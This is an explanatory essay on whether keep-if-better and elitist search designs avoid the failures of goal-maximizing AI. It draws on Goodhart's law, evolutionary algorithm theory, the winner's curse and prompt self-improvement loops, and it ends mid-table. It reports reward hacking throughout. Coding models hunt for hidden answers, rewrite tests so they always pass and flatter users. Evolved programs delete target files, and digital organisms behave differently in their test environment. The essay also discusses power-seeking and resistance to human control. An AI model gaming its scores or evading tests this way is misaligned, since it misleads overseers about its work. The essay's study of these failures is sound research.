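# Keeping the best behavior found so far as an alternative to maximizing goals

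## What these designs are and which failures they are meant to avoid

Many AI systems are developed by trial and comparison. A program, or the people running it, keeps the best behavior found so far, tries a change, and adopts the change only if the result scores better. Evolutionary search works this way, as did many of the AI agents that ran experiments on their own in 2025 and 2026. Related designs change behavior only a little at a time, keep it close to that of a trusted system, or stop searching once a result is good enough.

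Engineers had practical reasons for much of this. *Never Worse, Mostly Better*, a paper from Nvidia's research arm, points out that an agent in deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by rewarding it) can improve on average and still get abruptly worse late in training, so it makes sense to keep a copy of the best version. These designs also appeal to people who study the risks of advanced AI, because they need not compute which possible action would best achieve a goal. Some of these people regard an agent that does compute this as dangerous in itself. The forum post *Aspiration-Based Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* takes as its main hypothesis that developers must never let an artificial general intelligence aim to maximize any function that evaluates the state or trajectory of the world. Whether the alternatives are safer depends on what goes wrong with maximizers and which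 of those problems each design addresses.

### Policies, scores and maximizers

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes it as $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of taking action $a$ after history $h$, where the history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. Policies range from simple ones, like a thermostat's, to complicated ones, like that of a language model that edits software. "Behavior" here means the whole policy rather than a single act.

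Designers can rarely write down or measure the true value of a policy, so they choose between policies using a proxy score, such as the share of tests a program passes or the minutes users spend on a site. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the "proxy gap" as the true value minus the proxy score.

A maximizer is an agent that picks whatever option has the highest expected score among all those it can consider:

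$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \pi]$$

Levine gives the classical argument for expecting agents to maximize, a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started but poorer, so competition may weed such agents out. Reinforcement learning also supplies an explicit number to maximize. But exact maximization requires comparing exponentially many possible futures, which no real machine can do. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) lists three errors that keep trained models short of their training objective: the model cannot represent the ideal policy, the training data are only a sample, and the training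 run ends before it reaches the optimum. Since all real systems fall short of maximizing, the important question is which ways of falling short help.

### What maximizers are accused of

Reward hacking, the best documented of the failures, means raising the proxy score without raising the true value, or while lowering it. Wang and colleagues collect examples of language models padding answers because human raters tend to prefer long ones, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and rewriting a software test so that it always passes.

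Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models problems in an environment hardened so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. They looked in the project's history for the official fix, then in the raw storage underneath that history, then in the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Gui thinks they had learned to do this in training environments where the answer did leak. A comparison within one model family fits that explanation. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as only suggestive and warns against pooling such rates across different tests.

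Reward hacking evidently does not require a maximizer in the strict sense, since none of these models is one. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an automated research agent that developed the same problem through ordinary repeated experiments. The agent sorted items into a hierarchy of clusters and was measured partly on how coherent the clusters were. It found that a larger codebook, which produces finer clusters, easily raised coherence, while the deep levels of the hierarchy collapsed into single-member clusters. The engineers added a constraint and another measure. In 15 runs and more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three of their usability criteria at once.

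Extreme side effects come from what a score leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people value, limited resources that force trade-offs among them, and a robot whose proxy score includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if the robot's improvements converge, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by giving up a little of that attribute and spending the freed resources on one that counts, so it would not yet have converged.

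Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the minimum for each attribute is zero, a system scored only on revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 in each of those and nothing in the others, for a total of about 14. The minimum of zero limits the loss. If an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, and gains in the others can offset only so much of that fall, the total can become arbitrarily low.

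Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, attribute the worst cases to competence. In their example, a robot running a random, untrained policy falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot maximizing a random reward function rearranges the world into something people would not recognize. Under the paper's conditions, a fixed score that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Another result is that constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives outcomes that are valuable as well as safe. This is close to the hope behind the designs discussed here, though the right amount of constraint still has to be found.

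Power-seeking is the most disputed charge against maximizing goals. For a great many goals, an agent does better if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents changes to its goals. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimization therefore favors policies that resist human control, since control rules out some high-scoring actions. Theorems about optimal policies support part of this argument, but critics dispute how widely the theorems apply. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how power-seeking could also arise without exact maximization, if training reinforces habits such as acquiring resources or seeking influence because they tend to bring reward. They count the flattery that chatbots learn from human feedback as a small case of influence-seeking.

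### Goodhart's law in two forms

Reward hacking and extreme side effects both stem from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted it to measure once it is chosen as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The causal form involves interventions that break the link between measure and goal, and the adversarial form involves other agents with goals of their own. The regressional and extremal forms require only selection by a score, so they are the ones relevant to search.

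In regressional Goodhart, the score is the true value plus random error, so choosing a high-scoring policy selects for both high true value and lucky error. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same spread. A policy that scores 10 then has an expected true value of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected true value of 10. The highest-scoring policy is on average worse than its score, but a higher score still predicts a higher true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone, and describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because someone who knows how large the errors tend to be can use Bayes's rule to discount the score.

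In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between score and true value breaks down at unusual values. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. First, the measure may rest on a simplification that is accurate only over the range people have observed, as when a straight line fits the middle of a curve. Second, the process may change past some point. For example, a wind gauge can read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so a link between readings and damage that held in ordinary weather fails in a severe storm. In either case, a higher score can indicate a worse outcome than a lower one, and a discount worked out from ordinary cases will not reveal this.

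The two are less distinct than this suggests, because error alone can make selection harmful, without any change in how the world works. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also study a score made of true value plus error. With normally distributed errors, they find only a very weak effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true value has, so that huge errors are more common than huge true values, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value.

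### The keep-if-better loop

The simplest of the designs fits in five steps:

1. Start with some policy, measure its proxy score, and call it the incumbent.
2. Make a candidate by changing the incumbent.
3. Measure the candidate's proxy score.
4. If the candidate scores higher, make it the new incumbent. Otherwise discard it.
5. Stop if the stopping condition holds. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (section 13.2, *Evolutionary Algorithms*) describes policy search similarly, as a local search that evaluates a policy by running it in its environment multiple times. "Better" in step 4 means better by the proxy score, so the best behavior found so far is the one with the best proxy score, and its true value may be anything.

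Designers can restrain the loop at four places, beginning with the acceptance rule in step 4. The rule can require a higher score or, more strictly, a clear margin or repeated measurements. An evolutionary search is elitist if it never replaces its best solution with a worse one. Given unlimited time, an elitist search whose changes can reach every policy will find one with the highest possible score.

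Another option is to limit the size of each step, in step 2. A trust region limits how far one update can move a policy from the current one. Because the limit is measured from the current policy, many small updates can still add up to a large change. The robot of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell improves its world gradually and still drives the attributes its goal doesn't mention to their minimum.

A limit on the distance from a reference policy stays where it is. The reference is a fixed policy that the designers trust, and the usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

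$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows large when the new policy often does things the reference almost never does. In training language models on human preferences, developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains the appeal of keeping the divergence small: very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference remain very unlikely.

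That leaves the stopping point, in step 5. A satisficer stops at any option that reaches a set threshold, and a training run can be planned to end early. Maier and colleagues recommend stopping early with a safety margin, because nobody can tell in advance when the proxy will stop tracking the real goal. This also makes it hard to decide how early to stop.

### The search and the policy it finds

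All four restraints act on the process that searches for a policy. The policy it finds may or may not be a maximizer itself. Demski's *Selection vs Control* makes a similar distinction between two kinds of optimizer. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one; only the final output matters. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets a single path through the world, and every decision along it matters.

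People have selected bottle caps for keeping water in bottles, but a bottle cap doesn't search for anything itself. A thermostat corrects the temperature without comparing alternatives. A chess program is a controller with selection inside it, since it plays one game but examines many moves before making each of its own. Demski adds that people very often find effective controllers by search, and that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to make it powerful. The distinction between selection and control is rough, and Demski doesn't define it formally.

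How restrained a search is therefore doesn't determine how restrained the resulting policy is. An engineer could maximize by testing every possible thermostat setting and keeping the best one, but the thermostat would still only switch the heat on and off. Conversely, a keep-if-better loop could make small edits to a chess program, comparing only two versions at a time, and keep a program that picks its highest-rated move every turn. The training score doesn't determine the policy's goal either. Levine warns that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training.

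### Ten policies

To compare the designs, suppose there are ten policies, with proxy scores from 1 to 10. A policy's true value equals its score up to 8, but is 3 at score 9 and −20 at score 10.

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| True value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 | −20 |
| Proxy gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −30 |

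A coding agent might write better and better programs up to a score of 8, fit its code to some of the tests at 9, and at 10 disable the tests and ship a product that destroys its users' data. This is extremal Goodhart without measurement error, because the score is a perfect proxy over most of its range and then fails at the top.

A maximizer compares the ten scores and picks the last policy, which has a true value of −20. Any other policy in the table would have served its designers better, including the lowest-scoring one. But the designers see only the top row, and nothing in it shows that the search should stop at 8. We should therefore ask whether a restraint on the search changes where the search ends or only how long it takes.

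## Search that never gives up its best solution

Never replacing the best solution found so far with a worse one seems like a safe way to improve. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which searches for solutions by random variation and selection, have analyzed such elitist rules mathematically since the 1990s. They mostly study toy problems in which a candidate is a string of $n$ zeros and ones and the score is a known function of the string, so they can prove where a search ends and how long it takes.

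### The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm

The simplest elitist search keeps one parent and makes one child at a time, hence the name "(1+1)". Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, describe it much like this, for a score $f$:

1. Choose a string $x$ at random, tossing a fair coin for each bit.
2. Copy $x$, and flip each bit of the copy independently with probability $1/n$. Call the result $y$.
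3. If $f(y) \ge f(x)$, replace $x$ with $y$. Otherwise discard $y$.
4. Go back to step 2 unless a stopping condition holds.

On average one bit flips per child, but the number varies. For long strings, a little over a third of the children are exact copies of the parent, and once in a while many bits flip together. The chance of producing one particular string that differs from the parent in $d$ places is

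$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{d}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-d},$$

which is tiny when $d$ is large but never zero. Step 3 is slightly looser than the keep-if-better loop, since a child with an equal score also replaces its parent. This lets the search drift across flat stretches.

With $\mu$ parents and $\lambda$ children, the algorithm also needs a rule for which solutions survive. Under "plus" selection, written $(\mu+\lambda)$, the best $\mu$ of the parents and children survive. Under "comma" selection, written $(\mu,\lambda)$, the algorithm discards every parent and keeps the best $\mu$ children, even if all of them are worse than the parents. Of the two, only plus selection is elitist. Doerr and Lengler (2018), in *Introducing Elitist Black-Box Models*, point out that researchers use "elitist" in several senses. Their definition requires the whole population to consist of the best solutions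 found so far, while others require only that one best solution survives. The package *evortran* (2025) lets users choose how many top solutions to carry over unchanged. According to its documentation, carrying over too many can make the search settle early and cover the space poorly.

### Why keeping the best leads to the maximum

In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994), Rudolph proved that the standard genetic algorithm of the time never converges to the global optimum, wherever it starts. In each generation, the algorithm recombines strings from its population (crossover), flips random bits (mutation), then draws the next population at random, giving each string a chance proportional to its score. Mutation can turn any population into any other, so in the long run every population keeps some positive probability, including those without the best string. The algorithm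 therefore finds and loses the best string infinitely often. *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* later answered a question of Rudolph's by showing that several common ways of rescaling the scores do not make the population converge to optimal members only.

Rudolph then gave the algorithm one extra slot, which holds a copy of the best string found so far and takes no part in breeding. With the slot, the algorithm converges to the optimum with probability one. Every string stays reachable, so each generation has at least some fixed chance of producing the optimal string, and the chance of not having produced it shrinks to zero as the generations continue. Once the optimal string is in the slot, it stays there because no later string can be better.

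For the (1+1) algorithm the calculation is short. In the worst case all $n$ bits are wrong, and a child still has a chance of $n^{-n}$ of being the best string. The probability that the search has not found it after $t$ children is therefore at most

$$(1-n^{-n})^{t},$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows.

This argument doesn't involve true value. With noise-free scores and unlimited time, an elitist search maximizes the proxy, even though it never compares more than two strings at once.

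The proof does need the score to depend only on the candidate. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) break that condition in *When Non-Elitism Meets Time-Linkage Problems*, using a score that counts the ones in the current string but subtracts $n$ if the previous string began with a 1. Suppose the search moves from a string that begins with 0 to one that begins with 1, before the other bits are all ones. The new incumbent scores at least 1. Each of its children follows a string that begins with 1, so it loses $n$ points and scores at most 0, and an elitist search can never accept a child again. Zheng and colleagues prove that the $(1+\lambda)$ algorithm gets stuck in this way with a probability that approaches one as strings get longer, while comma selection reaches the optimum. An AI agent whose earlier versions have changed its users or its files is in a somewhat similar position, and Rudolph's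 theorem does not guarantee where an elitist search will end up in that case.

### How long the search takes

Unlimited time is a large assumption, because the worst-case bound on the (1+1) algorithm's running time is of order $n^n$ for strings of $n$ bits. Hwang and colleagues cite functions that do take that long. For ten bits, $n^n$ is ten billion, although there are only 1,024 strings to try. The same algorithm is very fast on other functions, so its running time depends largely on how the score varies from string to string.

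The standard easy case is OneMax, where the score is the number of ones. If $m$ bits are still wrong, a child corrects one of them and leaves the rest alone with probability of about $m/(en)$, so the wait for an improvement is about $en/m$ children. Adding up these waits as $m$ falls to 1 gives roughly $en\ln n$. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives the more precise figure:

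$$en\ln n - 1.8925\,n + \tfrac{e}{2}\ln n + 0.5978.$$

For $n = 100$ this comes to about 1,070 children, out of roughly $10^{30}$ possible strings. Small steps and a cautious acceptance rule barely slow the search when every step toward the maximum raises the score.

Jump functions put a valley in front of the maximum. For a jump size $k$,

$$\mathrm{Jump}_k(x)=\begin{cases}|x|+k & \text{if } |x|\le n-k \text{ or } |x|=n,\\ n-|x| & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

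where $|x|$ is the number of ones. The search climbs easily to $n-k$ ones. From there, any string with a few more ones scores far lower, except for the string of all ones, which scores highest of all. An elitist has to flip exactly the $k$ remaining zeros in a single step. Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, show that this takes about $en^k$ children on average if $k$ is small compared with $n$.

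They also show how much of that time is due to the usual mutation rate of $1/n$. With a rate of $k/n$, which makes $k$ flips the typical number, the leap becomes far more likely. For strings of 100 bits, the expected number of children needed for the leap works out as follows:

| Jump size $k$ | Mutation rate $1/n$ | Mutation rate $k/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| 4 | 260 million | 20 million |
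| 10 | $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ |

A computer that scored a million children per second would need nearly eight million years for the bottom row at the standard rate, and about four years at the higher one. Choosing a good rate doesn't require knowing the jump size $k$ in advance. Doerr and colleagues draw a new mutation rate for each child from a distribution that occasionally gives very high rates, and this performs nearly as well as the best fixed rate for every jump size. In their experiments with a jump size of 8, it was at least 2,000 times faster than the standard rate.

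Crossover helps even more. If two strings each have $k$ zeros, in entirely different places, they differ in $2k$ positions. A child that takes each bit from a random parent gets the 1 in all of them with probability $4^{-k}$, regardless of the string's length. It is difficult, however, to keep such different parents in the population. Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, do this by preferring the most distant pairs as parents, and prove an expected time of order $k4^k n\log n$ for a suitable population size. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2026) studies a variant that runs a local search from each candidate before scoring it. On a test problem where the plain algorithm must flip $k$ bits at once, the variant encounters no local optima, though each of its steps requires more evaluations.

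In each of these cases, the researchers changed how the search proposes or scores candidates, without relaxing the acceptance rule. The search then got past a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it for millions of years. Engineers routinely make improvements like these to get better scores, and a language model that rewrites a whole program in one edit can also take very large steps.

### Whether it helps to discard the best

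On Jump functions, comma selection doesn't help the search escape a local optimum, even though it can accept a worse string and continue from there. Doerr (2021), in *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, found that for all reasonable settings, the $(\mu,\lambda)$ algorithm takes at least as long as the $(\mu+\lambda)$ algorithm, apart from lower-order terms.

The ratio of children to parents explains much of this. With clearly fewer than $e \approx 2.7$ children per parent, the algorithm loses good solutions so often that it needs exponential time on any function with few optima. With clearly more, and enough children overall, it loses them so rarely that it behaves like an elitist algorithm. Doerr proves that on Jump the advantage over plus selection is already gone at two children per parent, so there is no useful range in between. The valley is also hard to cross because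 scores inside it rise toward the local optimum, so a search that steps in tends to climb back out on the same side.

Elitism does hurt on other functions, such as the Cliff function, which Doerr reviews. Its score drops by $n/3$ once about two thirds of the bits are ones, then rises steadily to the optimum. A search that accepts the drop can keep climbing. Plus selection almost certainly needs at least $n^{n/4}$ evaluations, while comma selection has an upper bound of order $n^{25}$. That bound is weak, since the two formulas give the same number for $n = 100$, and Doerr suspects that difficult real problems look more like Jump.

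*Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling, 2024) matters more for proxy scores. It studies OneMax with a bonus of random size added to a small, randomly chosen share of the strings. The bonuses are fixed, so scoring a string again gives the same result. Comma selection, with a suitable number of children, still gets close to the all-ones string in time of order $n\log n$. Plus selection gets stuck on a string with a bonus. Before it finds a string with enough additional ones to beat that score, it usually finds one with a slightly larger bonus, which is even harder to leave. If the bonuses follow a normal or an exponential distribution, the time plus selection takes to get near the all-ones string grows faster than any power of $n$.

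Lengler and colleagues were studying speed, but we can read the number of ones as the true value and the bonus as an error in the proxy. Under elitist selection, each new incumbent tends to have a larger error than its predecessor, and typically fewer ones as well. Comma selection drops the overrated strings after one generation and goes on improving the true value. In this setting, at least, keeping the best-scoring behavior is the less cautious policy.

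Doerr and Lengler study how much elitism slows even a cleverly designed algorithm. Their "elitist black-box complexity" is the number of evaluations that the best possible elitist algorithm needs on the hardest function in a given class. In one class, each function has two peaks, and the score measures closeness to the nearer peak, with a small bonus at the top of one of them. An elitist algorithm that stores a single string quickly climbs a peak, but half the time it reaches the lower one and can then improve only by a lucky guess among exponentially many strings. Random restarts solve the problem in time of order $n\log n$. Restarts do not help elitist algorithms in another class, where the best string lies at the end of a path of very low scores. A non-elitist algorithm that follows the path reaches it in time of order $n^2$.

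A search can restart without losing its best solution. Rudolph's extra slot never took part in the search, so developers can save the best solution separately and let the search move away from it or start over. This avoids many of the traps that would stop a strictly elitist search, so the combination is better at maximizing the proxy.

### The ten policies again

Suppose an elitist climber starts at policy 5 of the ten compared earlier and each time proposes the policy one place up or one place down, with equal chances. It accepts policies 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 in turn, after about ten proposals on average. The true value rises from 5 to 8, then falls to 3 and then to −20. From policy 10 the climber can only propose policy 9, which scores lower, so the rule meant to protect the best behavior makes it keep policy 10, the worst of the ten, permanently.

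Now lower the proxy score of policy 9 from 9 to 7 and change nothing else:

| Policy | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Changed proxy score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| True value | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 | −20 |

The same climber stops at policy 8, which has the highest true value. An outright maximizer would still choose policy 10. The dip at policy 9 kept the climber from reaching policy 10. The elitist rule doesn't explain the difference between the two runs, because it was the same in both.

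That protection is fragile. If one proposal in a hundred tries the policy two places up, the climber jumps from policy 8 to policy 10 after about a hundred more proposals. If it restarts at a random policy instead, each restart has a 15% chance of ending at policy 10, and a saved record of the best score would then keep it. The dip could also have blocked the climber from good policies. If policy 9 had its original score and policy 6 had its score lowered to 4, the climber would never get past policy 5, and the designers would miss three points of true value that they could have had safely. A dip helps them only if it lies between the good policies and the disastrous ones, and designers who knew where that was could rule out the disastrous ones directly.

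### Evolved systems that exploited their scores

Practitioners ran into this problem long before anyone used language models to propose changes. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand stories of evolved programs and simulated creatures that surprised the people who ran them. They picked these from 90 submissions as a kind of greatest hits, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such things happen. But they think the most common kind of surprise is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. The systems all used random variation and some form of selection, though not all followed a strict elitist rule.

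In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. Peter Krcah later scored creatures by how high their center of gravity rose, and sometimes got tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures with a heavy head on a long pole improved their score nearly tenfold by kicking the foot of the pole into the air as they fell on their heads.

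GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored programs by the number of tests they passed. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program and checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files. One evolved program deleted the target files, and then it and all the competing programs received perfect scores.

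Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment came close to the last column of the ten-policy table. Feldt wanted to evolve a controller that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed in the simulator's memory and sometimes came out as zero, which scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Evidently the search could reach these solutions without first passing through lower scores.

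Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. As an acceptance test, he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs match those of the normal environment. Organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

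In most of these cases, someone looked at the behavior, found the flaw and repaired the score. The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 cases from across machine learning and argues that large models trained on internet data have not removed the problem and can make it worse. *Vulcan* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a language model wrote rules for managing a computer's cache as part of an evolutionary loop. After fifty rounds, the best rules appeared to beat a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%. Part of the gain came from under-reporting the memory the rules used for bookkeeping, and when the researchers read the code, they found the same fault in all fifty rounds.

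## Choosing the best by a noisy score

The proofs about elitist search assume that each candidate's score is known exactly. Developers of AI systems usually have to estimate the score from a limited test, and the estimate depends partly on which items the test happens to include. A rule against accepting worse candidates then excludes only those that scored worse on the test, which is a much weaker protection.

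A system's measured score can differ by chance from its exact score, which is the average it would get on an unlimited supply of similar test items. The exact score is still only a proxy for the true value. But even if it were a perfect proxy, a search could keep a new system that scored higher only by luck.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose three options are each worth exactly zero, and someone measures each with a normally distributed random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because the option that scores highest usually has a positive error. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

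The same thing happens when the options differ. Let $V_i$ be the measured value of option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its exact value. Call the option with the highest measurement $w$, for winner, and the option that is really best $b$. The winner measured at least as high as every other option, so $V_w \ge V_b$. Taking averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V_b] = \mu_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_w].$$

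So the winner's measured value is, on average, at least as high as its exact value. The two averages are equal only if errors cannot change which option wins.

The effect is larger when the options are more similar. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives figures for three options with evenly spaced values. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the winner falls short of its measurement by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and it is the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.21 and the winner is the best option 92% of the time. The original paper gave shortfalls of only 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation. A search that makes small changes compares options that are nearly alike, where the effect is largest.

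The overestimate also grows with the number of options. The forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook's estimate that it is about two standard deviations for thirty equally good options. The post takes its remedy from Smith and Winkler: combine each measurement with a prior estimate, which pulls uncertain measurements down the most. A commenter there gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by a random amount of up to 19, and the highest of them reads 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

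### A formula for the overstatement

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the size of the curse for a keep-if-better loop in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, or generation, the loop produces $K$ candidates and scores them and the incumbent on the same $n$ test items. They model a candidate's measured gain over the incumbent as

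$$\text{measured gain} = \text{exact gain} + c + \eta.$$

The exact gains follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. All candidates in a generation share the error $c$, because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. Each candidate also has its own error $\eta$, with standard deviation $e$. Both errors average zero on a fresh set of items.

The common error doesn't affect which candidate wins. Apart from it, the measured gains are $K$ independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$. The highest of them exceeds their mean by $\sigma\kappa$ on average, where $\kappa$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution: about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Only part of that lead is real. The real share is

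$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2},$$

the fraction of the variation between candidates that reflects actual differences. Animal breeders use the same quantity, called heritability, to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will show up in its offspring. The rest of the lead is luck, so the winner's gain is too high by

$$\text{overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa.$$

In an example with four candidates, the errors are independent ($c = 0$) and the exact gains have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Only items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the error. If a rewrite changes the result on about a tenth of the items, the variance is about 0.1 per item, in the middle of the range Hu and Tang observed, and $e^2 = 0.1/n$. With 16 items, $e$ is 7.9 points, $\sigma$ is 8.2 points and $h^2$ is 0.06. The winner leads the average candidate by 8.4 points,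 of which 0.5 are real and 7.9 are luck. With 256 items, the lead is 2.9 points, of which 1.5 are real and 1.4 are luck.

Trying more candidates increases the lead mostly through luck. Sixteen candidates on 16 items would raise the real part of the lead from 0.5 to 0.9 points and the overstatement from 7.9 to 13.6. Errors that the candidates share reduce the overstatement. In Hu and Tang's runs, roughly half of the error variance was shared, which would lower the overstatement from 7.9 points to about 5.4.

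### How a loss gets recorded as a gain

The formula describes the best-measured candidate before the loop decides whether to accept it. The acceptance rule adds a bias of its own, even if there is only one candidate and so no competition. Suppose a change is harmful, with an exact effect of $-e$, and the measurement error is normal with standard deviation $e$. Over all such changes the error averages zero. But the loop accepts only changes that measure above zero, so the error has to exceed $e$, which happens about 16% of the time. Among the accepted changes, the average error is

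$$e\,\frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} \approx 1.53\,e,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The loop therefore records an average gain of $0.53e$ for a change that actually costs it $e$. In the example with 16 items, that is a gain of about 4 points on paper and a loss of about 8 in fact.

If every proposal were like this and the loop drew fresh items each time, it would accept about sixteen out of a hundred proposals. Together these changes would lower the exact score by about $16e$, though each would be logged as a gain. This is regressional Goodhart, with the exact score as the true value.

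A better rule takes into account what proposals are usually like. For independent errors, Hu and Tang show that the rule with the best expected result for a single decision accepts the winner only if its measured gain exceeds

$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average exact effect of a proposal. Accepting any measured gain is right only if proposals are neutral on average. Suppose instead that the average proposal costs 2 points. In the example, the threshold is then about 2 points with 256 items but 31 points with 16, or five more right answers out of sixteen. A loop with so small a test can hardly tell a good change from a bad one, and the best rule for it is to change almost nothing.

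### Models that rewrote their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models sorted questions into 50 types (TREC), sorted messages from bank customers into 77 intents (Banking77), or solved grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set, which it reused throughout the run, and replaced the current instruction with the best new version if that version scored higher. The researchers estimated exact scores on 600 other items that the loop never used.

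In some exploratory runs, the researchers scored every candidate on the held-out items. The first rewrite often helped, and on TREC 75% to 100% of first-generation candidates did. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, and rewrites lowered the score by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the proposals made little difference. When the researchers chose winners on 16 items, between 1% and 51% of a winner's measured lead over its generation was real.

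They then wrote down five hypotheses and ran a new study with eight runs per condition. This time they drew the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The results below are for the plain keep-if-better rule, in percentage points. "Inflation" is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy.

| Task and model | Held-out gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
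|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

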